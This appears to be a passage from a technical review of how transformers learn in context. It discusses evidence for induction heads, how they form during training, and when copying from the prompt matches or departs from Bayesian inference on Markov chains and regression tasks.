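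Changes in individual predictions also fit a copying mechanism. On the Harry Potter passage, the model became much better at predicting the last token of the recurring phrase "The Dursleys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head should make this mistake, but any predictor that learns from repeated pairs would tend to make it too.

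Olsson and colleagues point out that a common cause could explain the timing. The models might be learning at that stage to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. The evidence is also coarser for large models, because they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of training for these, compared with 200 for small ones.

Another difficulty is that the score was nearly the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. Even if induction heads explained the whole score, they might not explain few-shot success, since Yin and Steinhardt's ablations suggested that other heads were responsible for it.

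To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key from the position before it:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

The model learns the number α during training, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is small, the key at B comes mostly from A, so the head can find B without help from a previous-token head. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models should now improve and deeper models might improve earlier, and both happened. This result also weakens the common-cause explanation for one-layer models, which have no second attention layer to combine with the first. It is much weaker evidence about large models, which have the capacity for other mechanisms as well.

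The strongest evidence came from ablation, in which Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from their small models. In the attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, also cites ablations in the attention-only model as causal evidence.

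In these ablations, Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero but kept the attention patterns of later heads fixed. Removing a previous-token head therefore leaves the induction head attending to the right token, so the test measures the effect of what a head writes but misses any help it gives later heads in finding that token. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that removing these heads made the model worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for in-context learning to improve.

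In models with MLPs, in-context learning could also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, which makes the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their large models because of the computation required, so their causal evidence covers only models with up to six layers.

### From literal copying to matching by similarity

Literal copying can't explain most of what people use in-context learning for. A translation prompt, for example, rarely contains the answer. The wide claim therefore depends on a looser version of the rule:

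A* B* … A → B

Here A* resembles A and B* resembles B in some internal representation, even if the tokens differ. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar earlier case and predicts a similar outcome.

Their fourth argument is that some heads in the 40-layer model seem to work this way. When the model processed the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the earlier word whose translation came next, moving back and forth where the word order differed.

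Another head handled an invented classification task. Each line contained two words and a number: 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. At the colon before each number, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category. Attention spread evenly over the earlier numbers would put about 25% there. For "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with it.

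Both heads also passed the test on repeated random tokens, with prefix-matching scores of 0.85 for the translation head and 0.94 for the classification head. A head that mostly did literal copying scored 0.75. These are selected examples from one model, and Olsson and colleagues present them only as evidence of plausibility.

The fifth argument is that the mechanism of induction heads should lower the loss on later tokens, because a method that finds earlier cases and repeats their outcomes should improve as the text provides more cases. Olsson and colleagues found no good alternative explanation in the two-layer attention-only model. Simple copying heads, for example, would not explain it well because they also exist in one-layer models, where in-context learning barely develops. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same circuit could perform more abstract tasks if it compared meanings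 or categories instead of exact tokens. But they had fully analysed only a few induction heads, all in small models, and could not do the same in models with MLPs.

The last argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Models of all sizes with more than one layer went through the same abrupt change and ended with similar scores, so the simplest explanation is that the same mechanism is responsible in all of them. The best alternative, according to Olsson and colleagues, is that large models have many more heads, so other combinations of heads could form in the same window and, above a certain size, together contribute more than induction heads do.

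#### Whether the name still covers one mechanism

The classification task shows how much the looser rule adds. Every number in the prompt follows a colon, so a head that matched only the current token would attend equally to all the earlier numbers. To attend more to the right ones, the head needs a query containing the categories of both words on the current line, and keys containing the categories of the words on earlier lines. Earlier layers have to classify January as a month and bird as an animal, and move both categories to the colon's position. The induction head then uses this information to find a match, so ablating the head would not reveal which components computed the categories that make the two lines alike.

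The heads can also differ in what they write. The translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the literal copying head. It did not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, even when it attended to the right word. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further. If so, the translation head may pass on a word's meaning for other components to express in German, whereas the literal copying head raises the logit of the word itself.

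Olsson and colleagues offer two ways to connect the abstract and literal behaviours. The head may run a general matching algorithm, of which literal copying is a special case, much as copying an English sentence is a special case of translation. Or it may copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly, but behave more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers. The random-token test can't distinguish between these explanations because random sequences contain no meanings or categories to match.

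In large models, "induction head" refers to a step that several mechanisms share, which is attending to whatever followed something similar earlier in the context. Even literal copying has at least two versions. This makes the broad claim harder to test, because if any learned similarity counts, almost any successful use of examples could fit the rule. The Bayesian account has the same problem if the concepts a model knows aren't specified in advance. A fair test has to specify which features a head matches and predict where it will fail.

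The induction-head account also has trouble with the shortened Curie prompt, "Albert Einstein was German. Marie Curie was". A head that matches by similarity could pair Curie with Einstein and attend to "German", but a word similar to "German" could be any nationality. Translation is easier for the account to explain because the earlier word largely determines the answer. For facts such as Curie's nationality, an induction head could at most indicate what kind of answer to give, and some other component would have to supply the answer.

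### How induction heads form

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why these heads appear so suddenly. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on a small classification task. Each sequence contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image from one of the two classes. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could not memorise which label belonged to which class. The model first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

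To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they fixed selected activations at the values a finished circuit would produce, so the network only had to learn the rest. They identified three parts that have to work together:

- a layer-1 head that attends to the previous token and copies it forward
- a match between the induction head's query and that copied information
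- the copying of the attended label to the output

Supplying perfect attention to the previous token from the start did not remove the sudden change. Supplying the first part in full shortened it from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. With everything except the third part supplied, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau.

A simple product shows why three gradually learned parts can produce a sudden jump. Suppose a model's success depends on a × b × c, and all three start at 0.1. The gradient on a is proportional to b × c, or 0.01, so a barely changes, and the same is true of b and c. If b and c are already 1, the gradient on a is 100 times larger. Each part therefore improves slowly until the others are in place, so the loss can change abruptly even if the whole mechanism did not appear at once.

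More image classes made matching harder to learn, and more labels made copying harder to learn. Either change delayed the circuit's formation. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

Their trained network also had more induction heads than it needed. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. The strongest reached about 98% accuracy alone, but the other seven together did equally well. Ablating any other single head made almost no difference. Three previous-token heads supported the induction heads, but the two kinds were not paired one to one. The single-head ablations that Olsson and colleagues used could therefore underestimate how much induction heads contribute, especially in larger models with more heads.

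In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer that reads a list of item–label pairs and has to give the label of a repeated item. They proved that training changes its weights along only 19 directions, however large the model is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, every update uses the entire data distribution, and the data have no preferred direction. In ordinary training runs, the weights ended up with the structure the proof predicts.

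Only three of the 19 directions had grown large by the end, and they closely correspond to the three parts that Singh and colleagues found. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed slightly faster than before. They then proved, under further simplifying assumptions, that the three always emerge in the same order:

1. **Output.** Before the attention layers have learned anything, they return an average of everything in the context. This average contains the correct label, so the model benefits from passing it to the output.
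2. **Matching.** An untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly over the tokens so far. The third item, for example, gets a weight of 1/6 at its own label but only 1/8 at the next label. This slight difference is enough for the second layer to start matching the repeated item to the right label.
3. **Previous-token attention.** Once the other two are in place, sharper attention to the preceding item improves the answer directly, so this part develops quickly.

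The previous-token head performs the first step when the circuit runs, but in this model it forms last. With N pairs in the context, the early signal for matching is proportional to 1/N², so for long lists of pairs the total training time grows roughly as N².

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the timing on English web text. They trained language models of 50 to 350 million parameters and also examined existing models with up to 7 billion. The number of training updates before induction heads appeared depended on the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context length C (the number of tokens per sequence):

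updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context to 2,048 reduces the updates to about 1,800 but raises the tokens to 60 million. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986. Model size made no significant difference, which agrees with Olsson and colleagues' finding that small and large models changed at about the same point.

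The formula probably doesn't transfer to every training set-up. Olsson and colleagues' small models processed about a million tokens per update with a context of 8,192 tokens. For those values, the formula has induction heads forming after less than half a billion tokens, several times too early. Olsson and colleagues used different data and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and either difference could have delayed the heads' formation.

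Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed for learning, while Muşat and colleagues found that they slowed learning. Much of this difference comes from the tasks. In ordinary text, a longer context provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from, although it makes the right match harder to find. In Muşat and colleagues' task, every update already uses all the data and the answer always appears once in the list, so a longer context only adds distractors.

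Repetition in the training data determines whether the heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues varied two quantities: how often a token recurs after an earlier pair A B, and how often B follows when A recurs. They call these frequency and reliability. Across 60 models, they fitted a boundary between data that produced induction heads and data that did not:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

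If 1% of tokens complete such a recurrence, B has to follow about 89% of the time for the heads to form, compared with about 16% of the time if 90% of tokens do. No induction heads formed on natural text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. But Tom Lieberum, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, reported that models easily learned induction from artificial data with contexts of only four tokens. The minimum context length therefore seems to depend on how useful copying is in the training data.

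Aoyama and colleagues also tested whether grouping words into categories encourages induction heads, since the more abstract heads seem to match by category. Grouping mattered only near the boundary. In one case there, heads formed only when the data had categories, dependence between neighbouring words, and word frequencies like those of natural language, with a few very common words and many rare ones. The main score in these experiments again came from repeated random tokens. It can show when literal matching appears, but a head could score well long before it can match "January bird" to "April fish".

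## When copying and Bayesian inference predict the same thing, and when they differ

An induction head that finds several earlier matches can average over what followed them. For some data sources, this average is nearly the same as the Bayesian forecast, so the same calculation could fit both accounts. Both forecasts have exact formulas for Markov chains, so we can work out when this happens there.

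In Xie and colleagues' theory, hidden states emit the tokens. In an ordinary Markov chain, the tokens are the states, so the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. A chain with C possible tokens has a transition matrix with C rows, and row i lists the probabilities p_i1, …, p_iC that each token follows token i. If every sequence comes from a new matrix, a predictor has to work out these probabilities from the sequence itself.

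### The Bayesian forecast as a smoothed count

A Bayesian predictor needs a prior over matrices. A convenient one draws each row independently from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which has the density

p(row i) ∝ p_i1^(α−1) × … × p_iC^(α−1)

With α = 1 the prior is flat, so every possible row is equally likely. An α well below 1 favours rows in which a few tokens have most of the probability, and a large α favours rows in which all tokens have nearly equal probability.

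Let n_ij be the number of times that j has followed i so far, and n_i the number of times that anything has followed i. Given the matrix, the observed transitions out of i have a probability of p_i1^(n_i1) × … × p_iC^(n_iC). The rows are independent, so transitions out of other tokens provide no evidence about row i. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this likelihood:

p(row i | prompt) ∝ p_i1^(n_i1+α−1) × … × p_iC^(n_iC+α−1)

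The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with n_ij + α in place of each α. The posterior predictive is the mean of p_ij under this distribution. For a Dirichlet, that is the parameter for j divided by the sum of all the parameters:

p(next = j | prompt ending in i) = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + Cα)

The prior therefore has the same effect as α extra observations of each transition, known as pseudo-counts. In the prompt "a b a b a c a", with three possible tokens, b has followed a twice and c once.

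| Next token | Frequency after a | Bayes, α = 0.1 | Bayes, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| b | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A statistical induction head estimates next-token frequencies by averaging over all earlier matches. Its output corresponds to the "Frequency" column, which is the Bayesian forecast without smoothing. This in-context estimation uses the statistics of the prompt, so it also works for sources that never appeared in training.

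The smoothing matters most when there are few matches. The Bayesian formula averages the observed frequency with a uniform distribution over all tokens, giving the observed frequency a weight of n_i/(n_i + Cα) and the uniform distribution the rest. In the example with α = 1, each gets half the weight. After 300 observations of what follows the token a, the observed frequency would get 99%.

Language models have far larger vocabularies. With 50,000 tokens and α = 1, a single earlier match raises the probability of its successor from 1 in 50,000 to only about 2 in 50,000. Raising it to one half after one match requires an α of about 1/50,000, a prior under which each token is likely to have very few different successors within a document. So a head that copies confidently after one match acts like a Bayesian predictor whose prior strongly favors repetition. This fits Aoyama and colleagues'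 finding that induction heads formed only when repeated pairs were reliable enough.

The link between counting and the Dirichlet prior also holds in reverse. The philosopher William Ernest Johnson considered forecasters whose probability for a symbol depends only on how often it has occurred and on the total number of observations, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) recounts. Under certain technical conditions, a Bayesian forecaster of this kind must have a Dirichlet prior. The statistician Sandy Zabell extended the result to Markov sequences, according to *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014). Forecasting from matches alone therefore does not avoid the choice of a prior.

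*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) notes that Johnson's restriction is reasonable only for categorical data, since it would waste information in continuous data. Tokens are formally categories, but many are similar, such as "January" and "April". A head that matches only identical tokens does not use evidence from similar ones, which Bayesian inference could use under a prior with related rows.

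### How counting heads develop

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on chains with two or three states, using the flat prior. They also showed by construction that an induction circuit with one head per layer is enough if the second head attends equally to every match. The circuit produces frequencies rather than the log probabilities that the final softmax needs, but they report that rescaling the frequencies linearly can come close to the best possible loss.

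The trained models also came close to the Bayesian optimum, and their attention patterns matched the construction. One-layer models did not reach this performance. The add-one formula is not quite optimal for these data, because the first token came from the chain's long-run distribution and so carries a little information about the matrix. The difference becomes negligible as the context grows.

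Training went through three phases. At first the models gave every token equal probability. They then based their predictions on how often each token appeared in the context (the unigram strategy). After a long plateau, they switched rapidly to using how often each token had followed the current one (the bigram strategy). Edelman and colleagues identified these phases by measuring the KL divergence between the models' predictions and those of each strategy throughout training.

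The unigram strategy is also a form of Bayesian inference for sources whose tokens are independent. So halfway through training, the models were close to a Bayesian predictor with the wrong assumption about the source. This is another reason to fix the prior before making the comparison.

The unigram strategy may also delay learning of the better one. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where overall frequencies were useless for prediction, the models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. A simplified model may explain this. Its first update pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens, but pushes the first layer towards attending to the current position instead of the previous one. Because the second layer's attention is still nearly uniform, the model is in effect counting single tokens. The first layer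 gets a useful signal to attend to the previous token only after the second layer has begun to match tokens. Muşat and colleagues found the same order in their task, with previous-token attention forming last. The evidence for this order was less clear in Edelman and colleagues' full transformers.

The simplified model also predicted that, before the circuit was complete, the first layer would favour positions an odd number of tokens back, even though only the position immediately before is useful. The transformers showed the same pattern.

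Edelman and colleagues then made the next token depend on the previous two. Models with three heads per layer began with uniform predictions, then used the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, and finally of triples, and ended near the Bayesian optimum. Models with one head per layer did no better than predicting from pairs.

A model can forecast from smoothed counts without attention, and therefore without an induction head. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) studies Mamba, a recurrent architecture without attention heads, and Feder and Urbanke cite the paper as showing that a single Mamba layer can implement the add-one formula.

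### Where the smoothing comes from

Pure counting gives zero probability to any continuation that has not yet occurred, so the loss is infinite if one comes next. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an induction circuit can avoid this in two ways.

One is soft matching. Softmax gives some attention to every available position, including those that don't match. Suppose that a matching position gets w times as much attention as any other. Let m_j be the number of times j appears after the first position, and m the total number of tokens after the first position. For an ordinary Markov chain, D'Angelo and colleagues' formula then reduces to

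p(next = j) = [(w − 1) n_ij + m_j] / [(w − 1) n_i + m]

With w = 20, the prompt "a b a b a c a" gives probabilities of 0.05 for a, 0.63 for b and 0.32 for c. These are close to the Bayesian values for α = 0.1 because m_j/(w − 1) takes the place of the pseudo-count α when we divide the top and bottom of the formula by w − 1.

But this pseudo-count is larger for tokens that are common in the prompt, whereas a symmetric Dirichlet prior gives every token the same pseudo-count. It also grows with the prompt, so if w is fixed, the smoothing never fades and the forecast stays biased towards overall frequencies, however long the prompt is. D'Angelo and colleagues' construction therefore increases w with sequence length to approximate the Bayesian forecast.

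The other way uses the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that many models place before the text. A head can give this token the same attention score whatever the prompt contains. If attending to it adds equal weight to every possible next token, each gets the same pseudo-count. In the example, each match has a weight of 20, so a weight of 60 on the BOS token, split equally among the three possible tokens, is equivalent to one extra observation of each. If the head ignores all other non-matching positions, the result is exactly the forecast for α = 1.

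D'Angelo and colleagues tested this with five tokens and chains in which the next token depended on the previous two. There are 25 possible pairs, so a 64-token sequence contains each one only about 2.5 times on average. With a flat prior and no BOS token, trained transformers attended to exact matches and to positions where only one of the two tokens matched. This brought them close to the Bayesian optimum, while strict counting did badly on short sequences. With a BOS token, they attended to it and to exact matches, and again came close to the optimum.

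In another experiment, pairs that shared their more recent token tended to have similar continuations. The models then kept using partial matches even with a BOS token, and they predicted better than smoothing with any fixed pseudo-count that D'Angelo and colleagues tried. A hand-built circuit with only two trainable numbers, one for each token of the pair, did as well as fully trained models. It gave more weight to a match on the more recent token, which is the informative one under this prior. The exact Bayesian forecast has no simple formula here, so the experiment doesn't show how close the models came to the optimum.

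These experiments weaken the contrast between copying and inference, because the attention weights of a head that copies can carry information about the prior. The evidence comes from small models and artificial sequences, and D'Angelo and colleagues fixed the BOS token's embedding by hand.

### Three states and two known chains

Copying and Bayesian inference make different predictions when the prior contains specific sources. Suppose there are three tokens, a, b and c, and half the training sequences came from each of two Markov chains. Chain 1 moves from a to b, from b to c and from c to a, each with probability 0.8. Chain 2 makes the reverse moves with the same probability. In both chains, every other move, including staying on the same token, has probability 0.1. The first token is equally likely to be a, b or c.

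The table compares four predictors on two prompts, and each cell lists the probabilities of a, b and c. The predictor in the last row gives the two chains a combined prior of 99% and the remaining 1% to an unknown chain with flat, independent rows.

| Predictor | After "a b c" | After "c c c c c" |
|---|---|---|
| Pure copying | no match for c | 0, 0, 1 |
| Bayes, flat independent rows | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.71 |
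| Bayes, two known chains | 0.79, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |
| Bayes, two known chains with 1% reserve | 0.79, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.63 |

After "a b c", the two observed moves have a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under chain 1 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under chain 2. The posterior probability of chain 1 is 0.64/0.65, or about 0.985, so the probability that a comes next is 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.1, or about 0.79. The moves out of a and b are evidence about what follows c because one concept determines all three rows. If the rows were independent, those moves would be irrelevant to c.

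A soft-matching head without a BOS token does worse than the flat prior here. With no match for c, it averages over the two later tokens in the prompt, so it assigns probability 1/2 each to b and c and 0 to a.

After "c c c c c", pure copying gives another c a probability of 1, since c has followed c all four times. The flat prior gives (4 + 1)/(4 + 3), or 5/7. Under either known chain, c follows c with probability 0.1, so the observed moves don't favour one chain over the other. The two-chain predictor therefore gives c a probability of 0.1 however many times c repeats.

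With the small reserve, four repetitions of c raise the probability of an unknown chain from 1% to 87%, because they have a probability of 1/10,000 under each known chain but 1/15 under the flat prior. The predictor therefore predicts from a known chain after "a b c" and mostly from counts after "c c c c c". If a language model copies from an unfamiliar prompt, this refutes only the version of the Bayesian account in which the model knows a closed list of sources. Whether a theory with so flexible a prior still makes testable predictions is a separate dispute.

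On long prompts from chain 1, the differences disappear because the observed frequency of a after c and all three Bayesian forecasts approach 0.8. Even after "a b c a b c a b c", all four predictors favour a. A test can easily miss the difference if it uses only long prompts from familiar sources or checks only the most probable token.

The predictors also learn at different speeds. Every move in chain 1's preferred direction multiplies that chain's odds by eight, whichever token the move starts from, so the two-chain predictor usually settles on a chain within a few tokens. The flat-prior predictor has to learn each row of the transition matrix separately. Over 100 tokens from chain 1, its total loss is on average about 7 higher than that of a predictor that knows the chain. The two-chain predictor's excess loss is at most log 2, or 0.69, by the regret bound described earlier.

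The two-chain predictor's output also depends on how often each chain appeared in training. If 90% of the training sequences had come from chain 1, its prior for that chain would be 0.9, and after a single c it would give a a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.45. The prediction of a head that only matches and copies would not change.

Whether these predictions differ therefore depends on the prior. Copying approximates Bayesian inference under a prior with independent rows and a small α, but differs from it when transitions out of one token are informative about transitions out of another.

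### Trained transformers where the forecasts differ

Feder and Urbanke's coin experiments include a test much like "c c c c c". They took the transformer trained only on coins with a heads probability of 0.2 or 0.8 and gave it sequences from a 0.4 coin. A predictor that counted heads would soon come close to 0.4, but the transformer stayed wrong, as its training prior implied. After 256 tosses, its loss was still 0.130 bits per toss above that of a predictor that knew the coin, slightly less than the 0.151-bit excess of the exact Bayesian predictor for the two training coins. For the transformer trained on all biases, the excess was only 0.003 bits.

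Another experiment tested predictions of what follows a token that has just appeared for the first time, when an induction head has no earlier occurrence to match. In one source with a 64-token vocabulary, each token's row of transition probabilities was a variation on a shared set of preferences, so transitions out of other tokens were informative. A setting called depth controlled how strongly the rows varied. At the greatest depth, after 64 tokens of context, the loss of a predictor based on overall token counts was 0.211 bits higher than that of the exact Bayesian predictor. The losses of two eight-layer transformers were only 0.012 and 0.007 bits higher.

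A soft-matching head without a match falls back on roughly those token counts. Given this result, the transformers must have used something better than that fallback, at least at this depth. The comparison uses 57 sequences, but the gap for token counts is more than four times its standard error. When the rows had no shared preferences, other transitions didn't help with prediction, and a transformer trained on that source gave all tokens almost equal probability, as the Bayesian predictor does.

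Feder and Urbanke then measured when copying becomes worthwhile. At depth zero, all rows are identical, so what followed a token last time doesn't help predict what will follow it now. They trained one transformer on ordinary sequences and another on the same sequences with every token after the first shuffled. The second could learn token frequencies but not which token tends to follow which. The difference between their losses on ordinary test sequences shows how much the first gained from token order.

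At depth zero, the gain was negative for the transformer and in a corresponding comparison between two Bayesian predictors. At depth three, after 64 tokens, the transformer gained 0.263 bits per token and the Bayesian predictor 0.262. So the transformer relied on token order about as much as the prior justified. Feder and Urbanke did not look for the circuit responsible.

In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) trained transformers on Markov chains with 30 states and α = 0.1. Models trained on few chains memorised them. With enough training chains and a large enough network, the models estimated the transition probabilities of new chains from the context, and an induction-head pattern appeared in their attention.

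Lepage and colleagues got a similar result from a single chain by randomly relabelling its states in each training sequence. The model then did about as well on new chains as a model trained on an unlimited supply of chains. An ideal Bayesian predictor for this training set would assume that chain and infer only the labels, so it should do badly on a different chain. The trained model learned a more general method than its training data required, as did some of Panwar and colleagues' regression models.

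A further experiment gave the states new random embeddings in every sequence, so the model could not attach fixed knowledge to any token. On chains with more than twice as many states as in training, this larger model did only slightly worse than the counting formula. Models with ordinary learned embeddings did worse on chains with fewer states than in training, and their errors grew considerably when α rose above its training value. Estimation from the prompt can therefore still depend on the statistics of the training data.

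### Tests that could separate the accounts

Looking inside the network helps distinguish copying from Bayesian inference only if the two calculations need different information. With flat, independent rows, a Bayesian predictor has to store only the counts, so finding counts in the activations fits both accounts. With the two known chains, it needs only the number of moves in chain 1's direction minus the number in chain 2's. Multiplying this difference by log 8 gives the log odds between the chains. Suppose a model stored this difference, pooled over all three tokens, and changing it altered the forecast after a token with no earlier match. That would be strong evidence that the model identifies which chain produced the sequence, because matching alone could not produce the effect.

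Ablation has a similar complication, because if induction heads do the counting for a Bayesian forecast, removing them destroys that forecast too. Removing previous-token heads is even less informative, since a model also needs to compare neighbouring tokens to tell chain 1 from chain 2. The useful test is to remove only the induction heads and check whether the model can still recognise a familiar chain. Small transformers trained on a fixed set of chains make this test practical.

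The table below lists the predictions. "Known sources" means a Bayesian predictor with a short, closed list of sources, and "flat rows" means one with the flat, independent prior.

| Test | Statistical induction head | Bayes, known sources | Bayes, flat rows | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen transitions: the current token has no earlier match | Falls back on token frequencies or an even spread | Uses other transitions to identify the source | Even spread | Yes, if the source makes one continuation likely that the fallback does not |
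| Novel source | Learns its transition frequencies | Stays with the known sources, however poor the fit | Learns its transition frequencies | Only against a closed list of sources |
| Speed of learning | Needs repeats of each token | Needs a few informative transitions | Needs repeats of each token | Yes, on familiar sources |
| Training frequency of a source | No effect on what a match predicts | Favours common sources, most strongly early in the prompt | No effect | Partly, because memorised word pairs can also favour common continuations |
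| Internal representation | Attention to matches, which yields counts | Odds between sources, pooled over all tokens | Counts for each token | Yes for pooled odds that affect the forecast; no for counts |
| Removing induction heads | Loses the prompt's transition frequencies | Survives if other components identify the source | Fails if these heads do the counting | Only on familiar sources, with previous-token heads left intact |

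## Small transformers trained on known sources: a separate circuit for each strategy

To separate the two accounts, researchers need a model whose training sources they know completely. They can draw K sources at random from a family, such as all Markov chains with ten states, and train a small transformer only on sequences from those K. They can then calculate two exact Bayesian forecasts for any prompt. The recognition predictor's prior contains only the K training sources. No predictor can do better on the training data, so a model that fits those data exactly must match it. The estimation predictor's prior covers the whole family, so it does as well on new sources as on familiar ones. The two forecasts differ on a prompt from a new source, so researchers can compare the model's forecast with both to see which predictor it resembles.

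### A task-diversity threshold in linear regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison with up to about a million training tasks. The tasks were noisy regressions with eight weights, as in Panwar and colleagues' experiment, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples.

The recognition predictor averages the training tasks' weight lists w_i:

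ŵ = Σ_i r_i w_i,  with r_i ∝ exp(−E_i / 2σ²)

Here E_i is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. If one task's error is larger than another's by 1, it gets e^−2, or 14%, of the other's share. The estimation predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the inputs seen so far and y their outputs. The training tasks do not appear in this formula at all.

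With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the recognition predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it shifted from that predictor towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the recognition predictor could. This shift was gradual for a fixed amount of training.

Raventós and colleagues then trained the models on more sequences per task. This should move a model towards the predictor with the lowest training loss, which is the recognition predictor. It did so when the number of training tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, the extra training moved the models closer to ridge regression instead.

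One possible explanation is that the transformer recognises tasks but stores them imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training task in the recognition predictor with a cloud of similar tasks. The transformer still outperformed this predictor, even when they chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks.

Another possibility is that the models above the threshold needed more training. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change it. With far fewer tasks than that, the model first approached ridge regression and then moved away, as in the "forgetting" that Panwar and colleagues observed. The training step at which it came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so quadrupling the tasks almost doubled it. Near the threshold this pattern did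 not hold, and the model kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their training runs were finite and used a declining learning rate, so they can't rule out that the model would move away from ridge regression much later.

The threshold also grew slowly with the number of weights per task, from about 2^14 tasks with 8 weights to 2^15 with 16 and 2^16 with 32. The number of training tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the models weren't succeeding just because every new task was close to one seen in training.

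"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks, since ridge regression is Bayesian under the broader Gaussian prior. The result is still evidence against the assumption in Xie and colleagues' theory that a model fits its training distribution exactly, because these models learned a predictor that was less accurate on the training tasks than the Bayesian predictor for those tasks, though more accurate on other tasks from the Gaussian prior.

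### Four strategies for a fixed set of Markov chains

Token sequences are closer to language than regression is, and they allow a direct comparison with induction heads. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains, usually with ten states. They found that four strategies could describe the models' forecasts. Each strategy uses either single-token frequencies (unigram) or transitions between neighbouring tokens (bigram) to either recognise a training chain or estimate the forecast from the prompt alone. They call recognition "retrieval" and estimation "inference", but note that both are Bayesian inference with different priors.

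The two chains from the previous section illustrate the difference. Chain 1 usually moves from a to b to c and back to a, and chain 2 usually moves the other way. After the prompt "a b c a b", the strategies give these probabilities:

| Strategy | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram estimation | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Bigram estimation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Unigram recognition | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
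| Bigram recognition | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The estimation rows add one to each count. Unigram recognition can't distinguish these chains because both produce a, b and c equally often in the long run, so it weights them equally and averages their predictions for what follows b. Bigram recognition counts four moves in chain 1's direction, which multiply the odds in favour of chain 1 by 8⁴, or 4,096.

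Park and colleagues used two tests to identify a model's strategy. In the first, they shuffled the prompt, which preserves token frequencies but destroys the transitions. A large change in the model's predictions indicated a bigram strategy. In the second, they gave the model sequences from a new chain and calculated the transition matrix implied by its predictions. If that matrix was closer to the training matrices than to an equally large set of new random ones, the model was relying on the chains it was trained on.

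Models trained on few chains used recognition, while those trained on many used estimation. With enough training and enough chains, they came to rely on bigrams. With an intermediate number of chains, the models began close to recognition, switched to estimation and then slowly returned to recognition. With 128 chains, for example, error on both familiar and new chains dropped after about 600 training steps, but error on new chains later rose again. A model can therefore learn to predict new chains and then lose that ability while its training loss is still improving.

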